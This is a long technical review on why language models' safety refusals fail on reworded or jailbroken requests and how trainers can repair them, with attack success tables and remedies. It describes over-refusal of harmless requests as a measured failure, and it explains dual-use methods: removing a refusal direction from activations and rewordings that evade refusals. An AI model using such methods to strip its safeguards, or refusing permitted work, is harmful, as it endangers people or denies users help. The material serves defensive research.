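A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can also look more informative than it is. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful requests in AdvBench from harmless ones in Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The probes were about 99.7% accurate on Llama-3-8B both before and after safety training, even though a guard model rated 92.5% of the model's answers to AdvBench as unsafe before that training. The researchers warn that a probe could reach this accuracy by recognising each dataset's topics or phrasing. Testing the probe on harmless requests with similar topics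 and phrasing to the harmful ones would help check for this.

### What the refusal direction can diagnose

Most earlier work measured activations at the end of the prompt, where Zhao, Huang and colleagues found the decision to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, scaled the refusal direction, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, to length 1. They removed this direction r from the activations x at every layer and position:

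x′ = x − (x · r)r

The models then stopped refusing many harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones.

Later research by Wollschläger and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found whole families of directions that could control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are identical. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals.

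Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests, so the categories were not interchangeable. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in reasoning models depended on the written reasoning as well as the activations.

Trainers can use the refusal direction to change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't help them much in finding out why a refusal failed. If the activations just before the answer show no sign of refusal, the model is probably about to comply, which the tester already knows from the answer. Strengthening the direction isn't a fix either, because the model would also refuse harmless requests more often.

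### Whether the model already has the knowledge

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, asked whether a refusal-trained model lacks the knowledge to handle shifted requests or has it but fails to use it. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by SFT on a small dataset of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests, and a large dataset of 5,000 harmful and 30,000 ordinary ones.

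They tested the model on a familiar set of 200 plain harmful requests and on four shifted sets: 200 requests placed in popular jailbreak prompts, 200 in a role play about a cipher, 100 in the past tense and 50 with persuasive framing. The first two columns of the table give the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent when the model always chose its most likely next word. The other columns give the ASR for the safest of 8 or 64 random samples, so a request counted as a successful attack only if every sample was harmful.

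| Test set | Small dataset, one answer | Large dataset, one answer | Large, safest of 8 | Large, safest of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 31.5 | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| Cipher role play | 50.0 | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Past tense | 66.0 | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Persuasion | 84.0 | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 |

Taking the safest of 128 sampled responses cut the attack success rate on shifted requests by an average of 60%. Wang, Qin and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety but that refusal training does not draw on it consistently.

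The drop in attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't support this conclusion, because any model that sometimes refuses will have a lower ASR when judged by its safest sample. If a model refused at random one time in ten, whether or not the request was harmful, the chance that all 128 samples were harmful would be at most 0.9¹²⁸, or about 1 in 700,000. Its ASR would be almost zero even though its refusals had nothing to do with harm. More samples also bring more judge errors and garbled answers, which lower the ASR further.

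The slow decline for past-tense requests is more informative. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of being harmful, only about 0.4% of requests would get harmful answers in all eight samples, but 32% did. After 64 samples, 20 of the 100 requests had received only harmful answers. Each answer would need about a 95% chance of being harmful for 64 in a row to have even a 5% chance. For those 20 requests, sampling gives little evidence that the model had knowledge it could have used. That claim is more plausible for the requests that received both kinds of answer.

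A better test would compare single-sample refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests in the same form. If the model refuses 10% of past-tense requests for a burglary method and 10% of past-tense questions about the history of burglary, its refusals do not depend on harm. If it refuses 10% of the former and none of the latter, it distinguishes them to some extent. Running the same test on a model trained only on the ordinary requests would show how much of the difference came from refusal training.

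### The domain-adaptation bound

Wang, Qin and colleagues explain the gap between familiar and shifted requests with a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another:

ε(test) ≤ ε(train) + d(train, test) + λ

- ε(test) is the error on shifted requests, here the ASR.
- ε(train) is the error on familiar requests.
- d(train, test) measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request.
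- λ is the error that would remain under the best single rule for both kinds. If a past-tense request for a method and a historian's question had identical representations, no rule could handle both correctly, and λ would be large.

With the large dataset, ε(train) was 3.5% and the past-tense error was 50%, so the other two terms must add up to at least 46.5 percentage points. Adding more familiar examples mainly lowers ε(train), which was already small. The larger dataset halved the error on plain requests, but the ASR rose on three of the four shifted sets. The amount of data may not be the only reason for these changes, because the share of harmful requests also fell from 24% to 14%.

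The bound alone can't explain why a refusal failed. It only sets a maximum on the error, so the error can be low even when d is large, and the original theory covers classifiers, not models that write free text. Wang, Qin and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions instead of calculating d. In their plot, plain harmful requests were separate from ordinary requests, but shifted requests overlapped with the ordinary ones. If the activations came from the end of the prompt, the overlap might only show that the model was about to answer both kinds of request. Measuring at the last word of the request would test more directly whether the model recognised it as harmful.

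One remedy is to train the model to reason from written guidelines before it answers. Identifying harm in that reasoning did not always prevent a harmful answer. One partly trained version gave its own draft a safety score of 0.0 out of 1 and then wrote the harmful answer.

### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

In October 2025, Yin, Leong and colleagues described a similar failure inside reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. Using refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary answers from a chat dataset, they trained a probe to predict refusal from the activations at the last position of a sequence. They then applied the probe at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

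In models with weak safety training, including two that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, the refusal score rose and then levelled off as the model reasoned about a harmful request. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

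They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%, which is good evidence that those heads contribute to the failure. But they counted every answer that was not harmful as a refusal, and they acknowledge that removing many heads can garble the output, so garbled answers may account for part of the reduction.

The high probe score during reasoning may also mean that the model recognised the harm but never began to refuse. All the refusals used to train the probe were responses to harmful requests, so the probe may partly detect harmful subject matter. The written reasoning can help decide between these explanations, for example if the model states that it will decline.

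Yin, Leong and colleagues also used the size of the drop to choose training data. For each of about 40,000 examples, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during reasoning, then kept the 700 examples with the largest differences. Training on these cut the ASR of the eight-billion-parameter model on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% for the full set. This shows that a small set can repair much of the failure, but the main comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, so it doesn't show how much the selection method contributed.

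### Stock refusals as outlier modes

Refusals can also fail because of how the training answers are written. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that stock refusals are "outlier modes", responses that are unlikely under the original model and nearly the same for every harmful request. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests opened with the same few words, while the most common opening for ordinary requests accounted for about 1% of responses.

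In a 100-step experiment, the researchers showed that a model learns a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence. They also measured the output-layer gradients that different training answers produced on the same four harmful prompts, and compared each with the gradient for the fixed refusal. A cosine of 1 means that the two gradients pointed the same way.

| Training answer | Loss | Gradient size | Cosine |
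|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal and the arbitrary sentence both required large changes to the model, while natural responses required much smaller ones. This evidence comes from only one batch of four prompts, and the answers differed in length as well as naturalness.

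To produce natural responses, the researchers weakened a chat model's habit of giving stock refusals, then asked it to analyse why each request was harmful and respond accordingly. For the question about the neighbour's house, such a response might explain why the neighbour would be in danger and suggest calling them. The table compares two versions of Llama-3-8B on AdvBench before and after further training on harmless data.

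| Further training | Measure | Stock refusals | Natural responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Harmful answers | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |
| Maths problems | Requests refused | 60.6% → 16.2% | 67.7% → 34.2% |

After the maths training, the model taught with natural responses kept about half of its refusal rate, and the other model kept about a quarter. The advantage was smaller with DPO. After further training, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 71.3% of requests when DPO had used preference pairs chosen for natural responses, compared with 75.4% when it had used the dataset's own pairs.

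These figures measure whether refusals survive later training, not whether they hold on reworded requests. The researchers did test the DPO models with prefilled answers and five jailbreak prompts, and the ones trained on natural responses gave less harmful answers. But that test did not compare stock refusals with natural ones, so it is unclear whether natural responses help when a request changes tense or language.

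Later training may damage a model's refusals more than its ability to recognise harmful requests. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, it began to answer new harmful requests, but its internal harmfulness score for them barely changed.

### Refusal triggers

Refusals can also come to depend on harmless features of the training requests. In March 2026, Xue and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. An uncensored version of Llama-3-8B refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before safety training. It refused all of the harmless versions after SFT on harmful requests alone, and 71.4% when training also included ordinary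 requests with helpful answers.

This last rate fell with further rewriting, from 70.6% for close paraphrases to 45.4% for versions that dropped several details. In a related experiment on Llama-2, the harmless requests that the model refused also had activations closer to those of the cleaned-up training requests. Both results suggest that the model had linked refusal to harmless details and phrasing.

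Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary training requests with 248 harmless ones based on the cleaned-up versions. This cut refusals on a difficult harmless benchmark from 99.9% to 59.2%, but the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The model trained with ordinary requests was an unusually poor starting point, since it had also refused 95.8% of school maths problems. The rates are approximate because the study detected refusals by matching keywords.

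The same dependence could explain missed refusals, if harmful requests get through when they lack the trigger. The study showed only that harmless requests were refused, so it is an inference that missed refusals have the same cause. The measurements by Zhao, Huang and colleagues are consistent with it, because their models refused some requests that they represented as harmless and answered others that they represented as harmful. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) provides further indirect evidence. Copying the MLP weights of a safety-trained model into its untrained counterpart restored refusals of 19 of 30 harmful requests, but also made it refuse 11 of 30 harmless ones. A second pair of models showed no such over-refusal, though that test had only five harmless requests.

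A trainer can test for a shared cause by varying the suspected trigger and the harm independently:

| | With the trigger words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A burglar asks how to get into the neighbour's locked house | The burglar asks for the same method in other words |
| Harmless | A tenant asks how to get into their own locked house | The tenant asks for the same help in other words |

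A model that relies on the trigger will refuse both requests in the first column and answer both in the second, whereas a model that recognises the harm will refuse both of the burglar's requests and answer both of the tenant's. Testing many such sets of four, with different topics and triggers, would show how often the two kinds of error occur together.

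## Making refusals hold on requests outside the training data

When a model refuses the direct question about the neighbour's house but answers it in another form, the simplest fix is to add that form to the training data. Other fixes change what the model learns from each example, in the hope that it will also refuse forms nobody thought to add. To choose between them, a trainer needs to know how well each fix worked on kinds of request left out of training, and how many more harmless requests the model refused afterwards.

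### Adding the missing form

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each answered with the same one-line apology. They used the same refusals each time and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in. GPT-4 judged the attacks. The rates are percentages, and the numbers of conversations are calculated from the shares.

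| Refusals as a share of the data | Ordinary conversations, about | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 900 | 0 | 61 |

The refusals carried over to new topics. The fine-tuned models were tested on 50 harmful requests absent from the training data, with 20 attempts at each. An ASR of 0% therefore means that all 1,000 attempts failed. With only 50 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

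At a 5% share, however, the model refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, a high rate of over-refusal. Every run used the same 394 refusals, so over-refusal rose because the model saw fewer ordinary conversations. Ordinary conversations are also an inefficient way to teach the difference between a past-tense request for a method and a question about history. Harmless past-tense questions on the same topics would probably teach it with fewer examples, as matched harmless requests did in the experiment by Xue and colleagues.

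After fine-tuning, the experiment tested only past-tense rewording, so it doesn't show that the fix spreads to other shifts. The model might have learned to recognise requests about burglary in more forms, or only to refuse questions about how people did bad things in the past. Testing requests in the future tense or in Korean would have helped distinguish these two explanations. The earlier finding that refusals spread mainly to prompts near the training examples is a reason to expect the second.

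Adding examples of a rewording to the training data is still a good choice when that one known rewording causes most of the failures. It takes a few hundred examples and no new training method. The trainer should also add harmless requests worded the same way, and keep at least one other kind of change to the requests out of training so it can be used for testing.

### Training for consistency

When a model refuses the plain question about the neighbour's house, that refusal is also a suitable answer to the same question inside a crime novel. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use such answers as training data in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The model first answers the plain request. The trainer then wraps the request in extra text, such as a role-play scene, and trains the model by SFT to give the wrapped request the same answer. The researchers call this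 bias-augmented consistency training (BCT).

Their other version, activation consistency training (ACT), matches internal states instead of answers. For a wrapped request w and a plain request p, it minimises

L = the average of ‖h(w) − h₀(p)‖²

where h stands for the activations of the model in training and h₀ for those of the model before training. The average covers all layers, but only the closing words that the two prompts share.

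The researchers built their training set by wrapping HarmBench requests in role play, adding text before or after them, or hiding them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases in which the model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. For DPO, they used the model's answer to the plain request as the preferred response and its answer to the wrapped one as the rejected response. The table gives results in per cent for two of the five models. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. "Older answers" means SFT on answers from the previous generation of model. "WildJailbreak" means the harmless prompts in that dataset that were written to look like jailbreaks.

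| Model and training | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildguardTest | Refused, XSTest | Refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8 | 47.2 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| Older answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 16.3 | 36.2 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Older answers | 6.1 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 30.1 |
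| DPO | 5.6 | 14.1 | 14.0 | 23.8 |
| ACT | 56.3 | 38.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| BCT | 11.0 | 18.4 | 7.0 | 10.6 |

BCT made both models much harder to jailbreak, but Gemini then refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. This side effect was smaller in Gemma. ACT prevented fewer jailbreaks but only slightly worsened results on most of the tests with harmless prompts. Combining the two methods on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

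These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar requests than they look, because the jailbreak tests mixed kinds of wrapping used in training with new ones, and the reported rates combine the two. A trainer repeating the experiment should report them separately. The over-refusal rates are also uncertain, since the two harmless sets had only 86 and 105 prompts. Irpan and colleagues left out harmless training examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding some would reduce over-refusal.

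They also tried NPO without any safe examples, but dropped it because it did not work well even after much tuning. This fits the earlier evidence that unlearning needs both a refusal term and a retain term to produce usable answers.

Answers saved from an older model may follow a policy that the developer has since changed, for example by refusing a question that the current model should partly answer. They may also be lower in quality, so training on them can make the new model perform worse. The clearest drop in performance came in a separate experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its accuracy on MMLU from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training it on its own answers lowered accuracy only to 89.1%.

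Older answers did less consistent harm in the refusal experiments, where they came from a recent predecessor. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused fewer harmless prompts after training on Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers than after BCT, while Gemma 3 27B refused more of them with older answers. MMLU scores were slightly lower with older answers for every model tested. Fresh answers are the safer default, but a trainer can still use a good dataset written by the previous model.

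Consistency training suits a model that reliably refuses the plain request but fails when users add context. It can't teach a refusal the model lacks, and without filtering it could make a model consistently unsafe. The added context must also leave the right answer unchanged. If a trainer paired a direct request for a burglary method with a question about Victorian burglars, the model would learn to refuse history questions.

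### Reasoning from guidelines

The guideline method of Wang, Qin and colleagues trains the model to work out whether a request is harmful before it answers. GPT-4o receives each harmful request with written guidelines that tell it to reason in steps, review those steps, and give them a safety score. Other models then check its output, and only examples that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal stay in the training set. The training prompts leave out the guidelines, so the model has to learn to reason this way without them.

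The harmful training requests were plain, so this is a fairly clean test of forms of request not seen in training. The table compares the ASR, in per cent, for ordinary refusal training and guideline reasoning on the larger dataset. The results are for two base versions of Llama-3.1, with each model always outputting its most likely next word.

| Unseen form | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
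|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Cipher role play | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

Reasoning helped with every form, but much less with persuasion than with ciphers. A larger model was not clearly better at past-tense requests.

In an experiment with the smaller dataset, training on step-by-step reasoning alone cut the ASR on the cipher role play from 50.0% to 2.5%, but barely changed it on jailbreak prompts, from 31.5% to 30.0%. Adding the review and safety score lowered the jailbreak ASR to 11.0%. Adding a final step, in which the model had to base its answer on the lowest score it had given, lowered it to 4.5%. Reasoning that identifies harm is therefore more useful when the model is also trained to base its answer on what that reasoning concludes.

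The gains were smaller on a chat model that already had safety training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ASR fell from 21% to 6% on past-tense requests, but only from 32% to 26% on persuasive ones, a difference of three prompts out of 50. Two published models whose training targeted their internal states had lower ASRs, 2% to 4% on both kinds of request. One was the Representation Rerouting model, and the other was trained to withstand harmful changes to its activations. Both had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

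If a model follows guidelines, a trainer can add a new one without retraining it. After seeing that the PAIR attack mostly worked by inventing roles and scenarios, the researchers added a guideline about them to the prompt. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 14% for the 8B reasoning model and from 58% to 4% for the 70B one. The same guideline made no difference to the 8B model trained only on refusals. However, the researchers had already studied this attack when they wrote the guideline, so the result doesn't show how the models would respond to a new attack.

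The main results measure helpfulness with tests of coding, maths and tool use, and the reasoning models did slightly better on these than the models trained on refusals. These tests would not show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests, such as one from a tenant locked out of their own home, so anyone using this method has to measure over-refusal separately.

### Drafting an answer and then checking it

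A disguised request may look harmless until the model starts to answer it. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, therefore train a model to write a short summary of its intended answer, check that summary against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. The user sees only the final response. For the burglary scene in a novel, the summary might show that the scene would contain a working way to get past the lock. Safe Unlearning relies on a similar idea, that harmful answers resemble one another more than the requests that prompt them do.

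Their dataset, ReSA, has about 80,000 examples. It includes harmful and harmless requests in plain form, disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, and prompts made with three other jailbreak methods. The researchers also trained a version on the WildJailbreak portion alone to separate the effect of drafting from that of the extra jailbreak types.

The table gives the ASR in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on StrongREJECT's 313 requests, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. TAP searches through many rewrites of a request, ReNeLLM rewrites it and places it inside another task, and GPTFuzzer varies human-written templates.

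| Training | Examples | TAP | ReNeLLM | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 62.9 |
| SFT on WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 52.1 | 24.3 | 0.6 |
| Draft and check, WildJailbreak only | 63,000 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 24.9 |
| Draft and check, all of ReSA | 80,000 | 9.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

None of the training sets included TAP or ReNeLLM. When trained on WildJailbreak prompts alone, drafting and checking did better than ordinary SFT on both attacks with a quarter as many examples. It did much worse than SFT on GPTFuzzer, although Cao and colleagues claim it did better on every attack. Their full dataset contains only 779 GPTFuzzer examples, harmful and harmless, yet training on it cut that attack's success rate to 4.2%. Covering more kinds of attack in training therefore still matters when a model reasons about its answers. The improvement on TAP may also depend on coverage, because ReSA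 includes prompts from PAIR, a similar attack.

The researchers found that training on 500 examples could work about as well as training on the full 80,000. They trained on the small set for 15 epochs instead of two, so they reduced compute by less than they reduced data. They tested this version on plain requests and three attacks, two of which also supplied ReSA training prompts, but did not test it on TAP or ReNeLLM. The result is a reason to start with a small experiment, but it is weak evidence that 500 examples would protect a model from unfamiliar attacks.

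With drafting and checking, Qwen's average over-refusal rate across three sets of harmless prompts fell from 7.1% to 5.5%. The many harmless examples in ReSA probably helped. Qwen's average score on maths, coding and general knowledge also fell, from 78.0% to 75.5%. It took about a third longer on a set of maths problems, but a variant that learned to skip the check on ordinary questions removed most of that delay.

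A draft written in reply to a harmful request may itself be harmful, so the developer has to hide it. The researchers also trained a version by reinforcement learning that rewarded safe drafts as well as safe answers. Its drafts were almost always safe, and its ASR under TAP fell to zero with the same judge. Separating drafts from checks also makes failures easier for a trainer to trace. In the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B, the check never passed a harmful draft as safe on the plain requests, but it did so on 8.0% of the PAIR prompts written against another model.

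### Reasoning learned through rewards

Kim and colleagues designed TARS so that the model finds its own way to reason about safety. After light SFT on another model's reasoning, reinforcement learning favours the answers with the highest reward:

- On a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 if a moderation tool rates the answer below 0.1 for every kind of harm, and otherwise 1 minus the highest rating.
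- On a harmless prompt, the reward is a helpfulness score between 0 and 1.
- On either kind, the reward is zero unless the model marks where its reasoning begins and ends.

A needless refusal receives little reward, while the model can choose any safe response to a harmful prompt. Some of the harmless prompts look harmful, so the model has to distinguish them from prompts that are harmful. Adding these ambiguous prompts reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe.

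The best-measured comparison is between TARS and SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Both models trained on the same prompts, half of them harmful. Under PAIR, 5.5% of the TARS model's answers were harmful when its reasoning ended properly, compared with 27.0% for the SFT model. The training prompts did not come from PAIR, but some came from another automated attack on an early version of the model, so both models had trained on disguised requests.

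Reinforcement learning without written reasoning gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning with written reasoning did best. The rewards may therefore account for much of the improvement. Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. When an optimised character string targeted the start of the reasoning, the TARS model failed to mark where its reasoning ended in 31% of cases.

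Of the reasoning methods, guideline reasoning has the clearest evidence on ordinary rewording, because its tests included past-tense requests and its harmful training requests were all plainly worded. The ReSA results are more informative about over-refusal and which training examples matter. TARS is worth the extra work of running reinforcement learning if SFT keeps producing either unsafe answers or needless refusals. None of these tests included translated requests.

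### Recovering after a bad start

DOOR trains a model to refuse even after a harmful opening. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a simpler form of this training, SFT on harmful openings followed by refusals, as one of their baselines. They averaged the ASR across six jailbreak methods, none of which supplied training prompts.

Recovery training cut Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate (ASR) from 10.9% to 2.2%, but the model then refused 74% of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%. On Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average ASR only from 47.5% to 39.6% and caused no extra refusals on XSTest. Gemma's ASR did not change on two of the six attacks, so the recommended settings may have been too weak for that model. Recovery training can lower the success rate of attacks that were not used in training, but developers have to adjust its strength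 for each model.

### Spreading refusal over several mechanisms

In many models, removing a single refusal direction is enough to stop most refusals. Coalson and Hong call such refusals "fail-open", meaning that a partial failure leads the model to comply, and propose training in which refusal survives the loss of any one part. They find a direction that controls refusal, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find another direction, remove both, and train again, for up to ten rounds. In each round they replace the activations h with

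h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that together span all the refusal directions found so far.

Across five models and the same six jailbreak methods, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 11.1% for recovery training. The next-best method, based on harmful changes to activations, averaged 2.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The training set contained only harmless prompts and harmful requests without jailbreaks, so all six attacks were new to the models. The weakest result was on prompts with scrambled word order, which still worked on Gemma-2-9B 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0%.

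Coalson and Hong report that the models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, the highest rate among the defences. Half of that average comes from XSTest, and the training set contained 200 other XSTest prompts. Yet Gemma-2-9B refused 24% of the held-out XSTest prompts, up from none before training. A trainer should repeat the measurement with harmless prompts from a different source.

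Tests on Llama-3-8B's internals partly support the explanation. Removing all ten directions raised the ASR on plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%, while the ASR rose to 97% in a version trained with only the latest direction removed each time. But the first model had been trained to refuse with those directions missing, so the test closely resembled its training. Five of the ten directions also showed almost no activity on harmful prompts. The results on unseen jailbreaks are better evidence that the method works than the number of directions.

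This method suits a trainer who has access to the weights and finds that many different jailbreaks weaken the same internal signal. It needs no examples of those jailbreaks. It would not help a model that does not recognise that a request is harmful.

### Teaching safety before post-training

Refusals learned at the end of training can fade when a developer later fine-tunes the model for something else. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) move some of the safety training to a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. For each prompt, harmful or ordinary, the base model writes a structured document covering the user's goal, relevant facts, possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model discards poor examples, and the base model trains on the rest.

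The same structure applies to both a maths problem and a request to break into an account, so the model practises thinking about consequences as part of ordinary reasoning. The researchers used about 185,000 prompts and 200 million tokens, far more than most of the other remedies need.

The researchers measured the average attack success rate on seven safety benchmarks before any further training. It fell from 30.4% to 8.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 34.1% to 6.6% for the 4B model and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the 8B model. They left out two other benchmarks that shared sources with the training data. The seven benchmarks contain both direct requests and jailbreaks, so the averages show transfer to other datasets but not to any one kind of rewording.

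The models also kept most of their safety after SFT or reinforcement learning on general data alone, which is the main reason to choose this method. Their scores rose on general tasks such as maths and following instructions, but those tasks don't include harmless requests that look harmful. Mid-training is practical mainly for developers who start from a base model. Someone who fine-tunes a finished chat model could instead use natural refusals, which lasted better under later training than stock refusals.

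### Choosing a remedy

The table matches each diagnosed failure with a remedy to try first. The pairings are inferences from how the methods work, since these studies did not compare the remedies on the same failure. With any remedy, the trainer still needs to choose the learning rate and checkpoint by testing on kinds of requests kept out of training.

| Diagnosed failure | Remedy to try first | What to check afterwards |
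|---|---|---|
| One known form gets through, such as the past tense | Add refusals in that form, with matching harmless requests | A form that is still missing from training |
| The model refuses the plain request but not the same request with added context | Consistency training | Harmless requests with the same added context |
| The model does not recognise the harm in a disguised request | Drafting an answer and checking it | Whether the draft or the check fails, and whether drafts stay hidden |
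| The model recognises the harm but answers anyway | Guideline reasoning that ties the answer to its conclusion | Persuasive requests, and over-refusal |
| The model begins to refuse and then complies | Training on refusals that follow harmful openings | Conversations with several turns |
| Many jailbreaks suppress the same refusal direction | Training with known refusal directions removed | Harmless prompts from a source not used in training |
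| The model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Matched harmless examples, or reinforcement learning with a separate reward for helpfulness | The ASR on direct and reworded harmful requests |
| Later fine-tuning weakened the refusals | Safety mid-training for a new model, or natural refusals for an existing one | Direct requests, after every further round of training |

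## Checking which findings apply to current chat models

Most of the studies behind these remedies fine-tuned open models with up to nine billion parameters on a fixed dataset, then tested them with single requests and no filters. The leading chat models of late 2026 differ in nearly all these respects. Some findings don't depend on these differences and should still apply, but others may not, so a trainer has to check each assumption separately.

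### Refusal figures for current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for three models from September 2026: Astra, the most capable, and the related Sol and Luna. The table compares them with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model in July. Dual-use requests are those where the answer could be used innocently or harmfully. In the agent tasks, the model uses tools in a simulated environment. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

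| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe requests handled safely | 94.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| Biology, dual-use requests handled safely | 91.1 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 96.2 |
| Biology, harmless requests not over-refused | 98.9 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Cybersecurity, chat | 98.3 | 97.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 |
| Cybersecurity, synthetic agent tasks | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
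| Cybersecurity, partly synthetic agent tasks | 98.5 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.7 |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, unsafe answers to severe biology requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while over-refusal of harmless ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures on its wider set of safety tests. The trade-off between them therefore seems smaller than in most of the fine-tuning experiments, but it remains in biology. The table doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't tell how much of the small differences is due to chance.

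OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity chat, so a large gain against jailbreaks doesn't guarantee a gain in ordinary conversations on the same subject.

A new release can also resist jailbreaks less well than the last, as the two GPT-6.2 models did. According to the news site Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that they are also less useful than GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity work that its rules allow.

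OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports results on difficult conversations based on real use. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within policy in 98.7% of conversations about non-violent crime, 93.4% about violent crime and 70.8% about gore. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models had handled badly, so these rates don't measure how often the model stays within policy in ordinary use.

These figures cover added context, deliberate attacks and the use of tools. They group requests by subject and setting, so a model could score well and still be weak on requests written in the past tense or in Korean. Even in Anthropic's tests in seven languages, a good average could include poor results in one language.

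### Offline training on fixed pairs

The DPO, ORPO and NPO studies used training answers that researchers had collected beforehand. By contrast, OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning on answers the models write during training. Automated attackers also generated some of the prompts for Astra's safety training.

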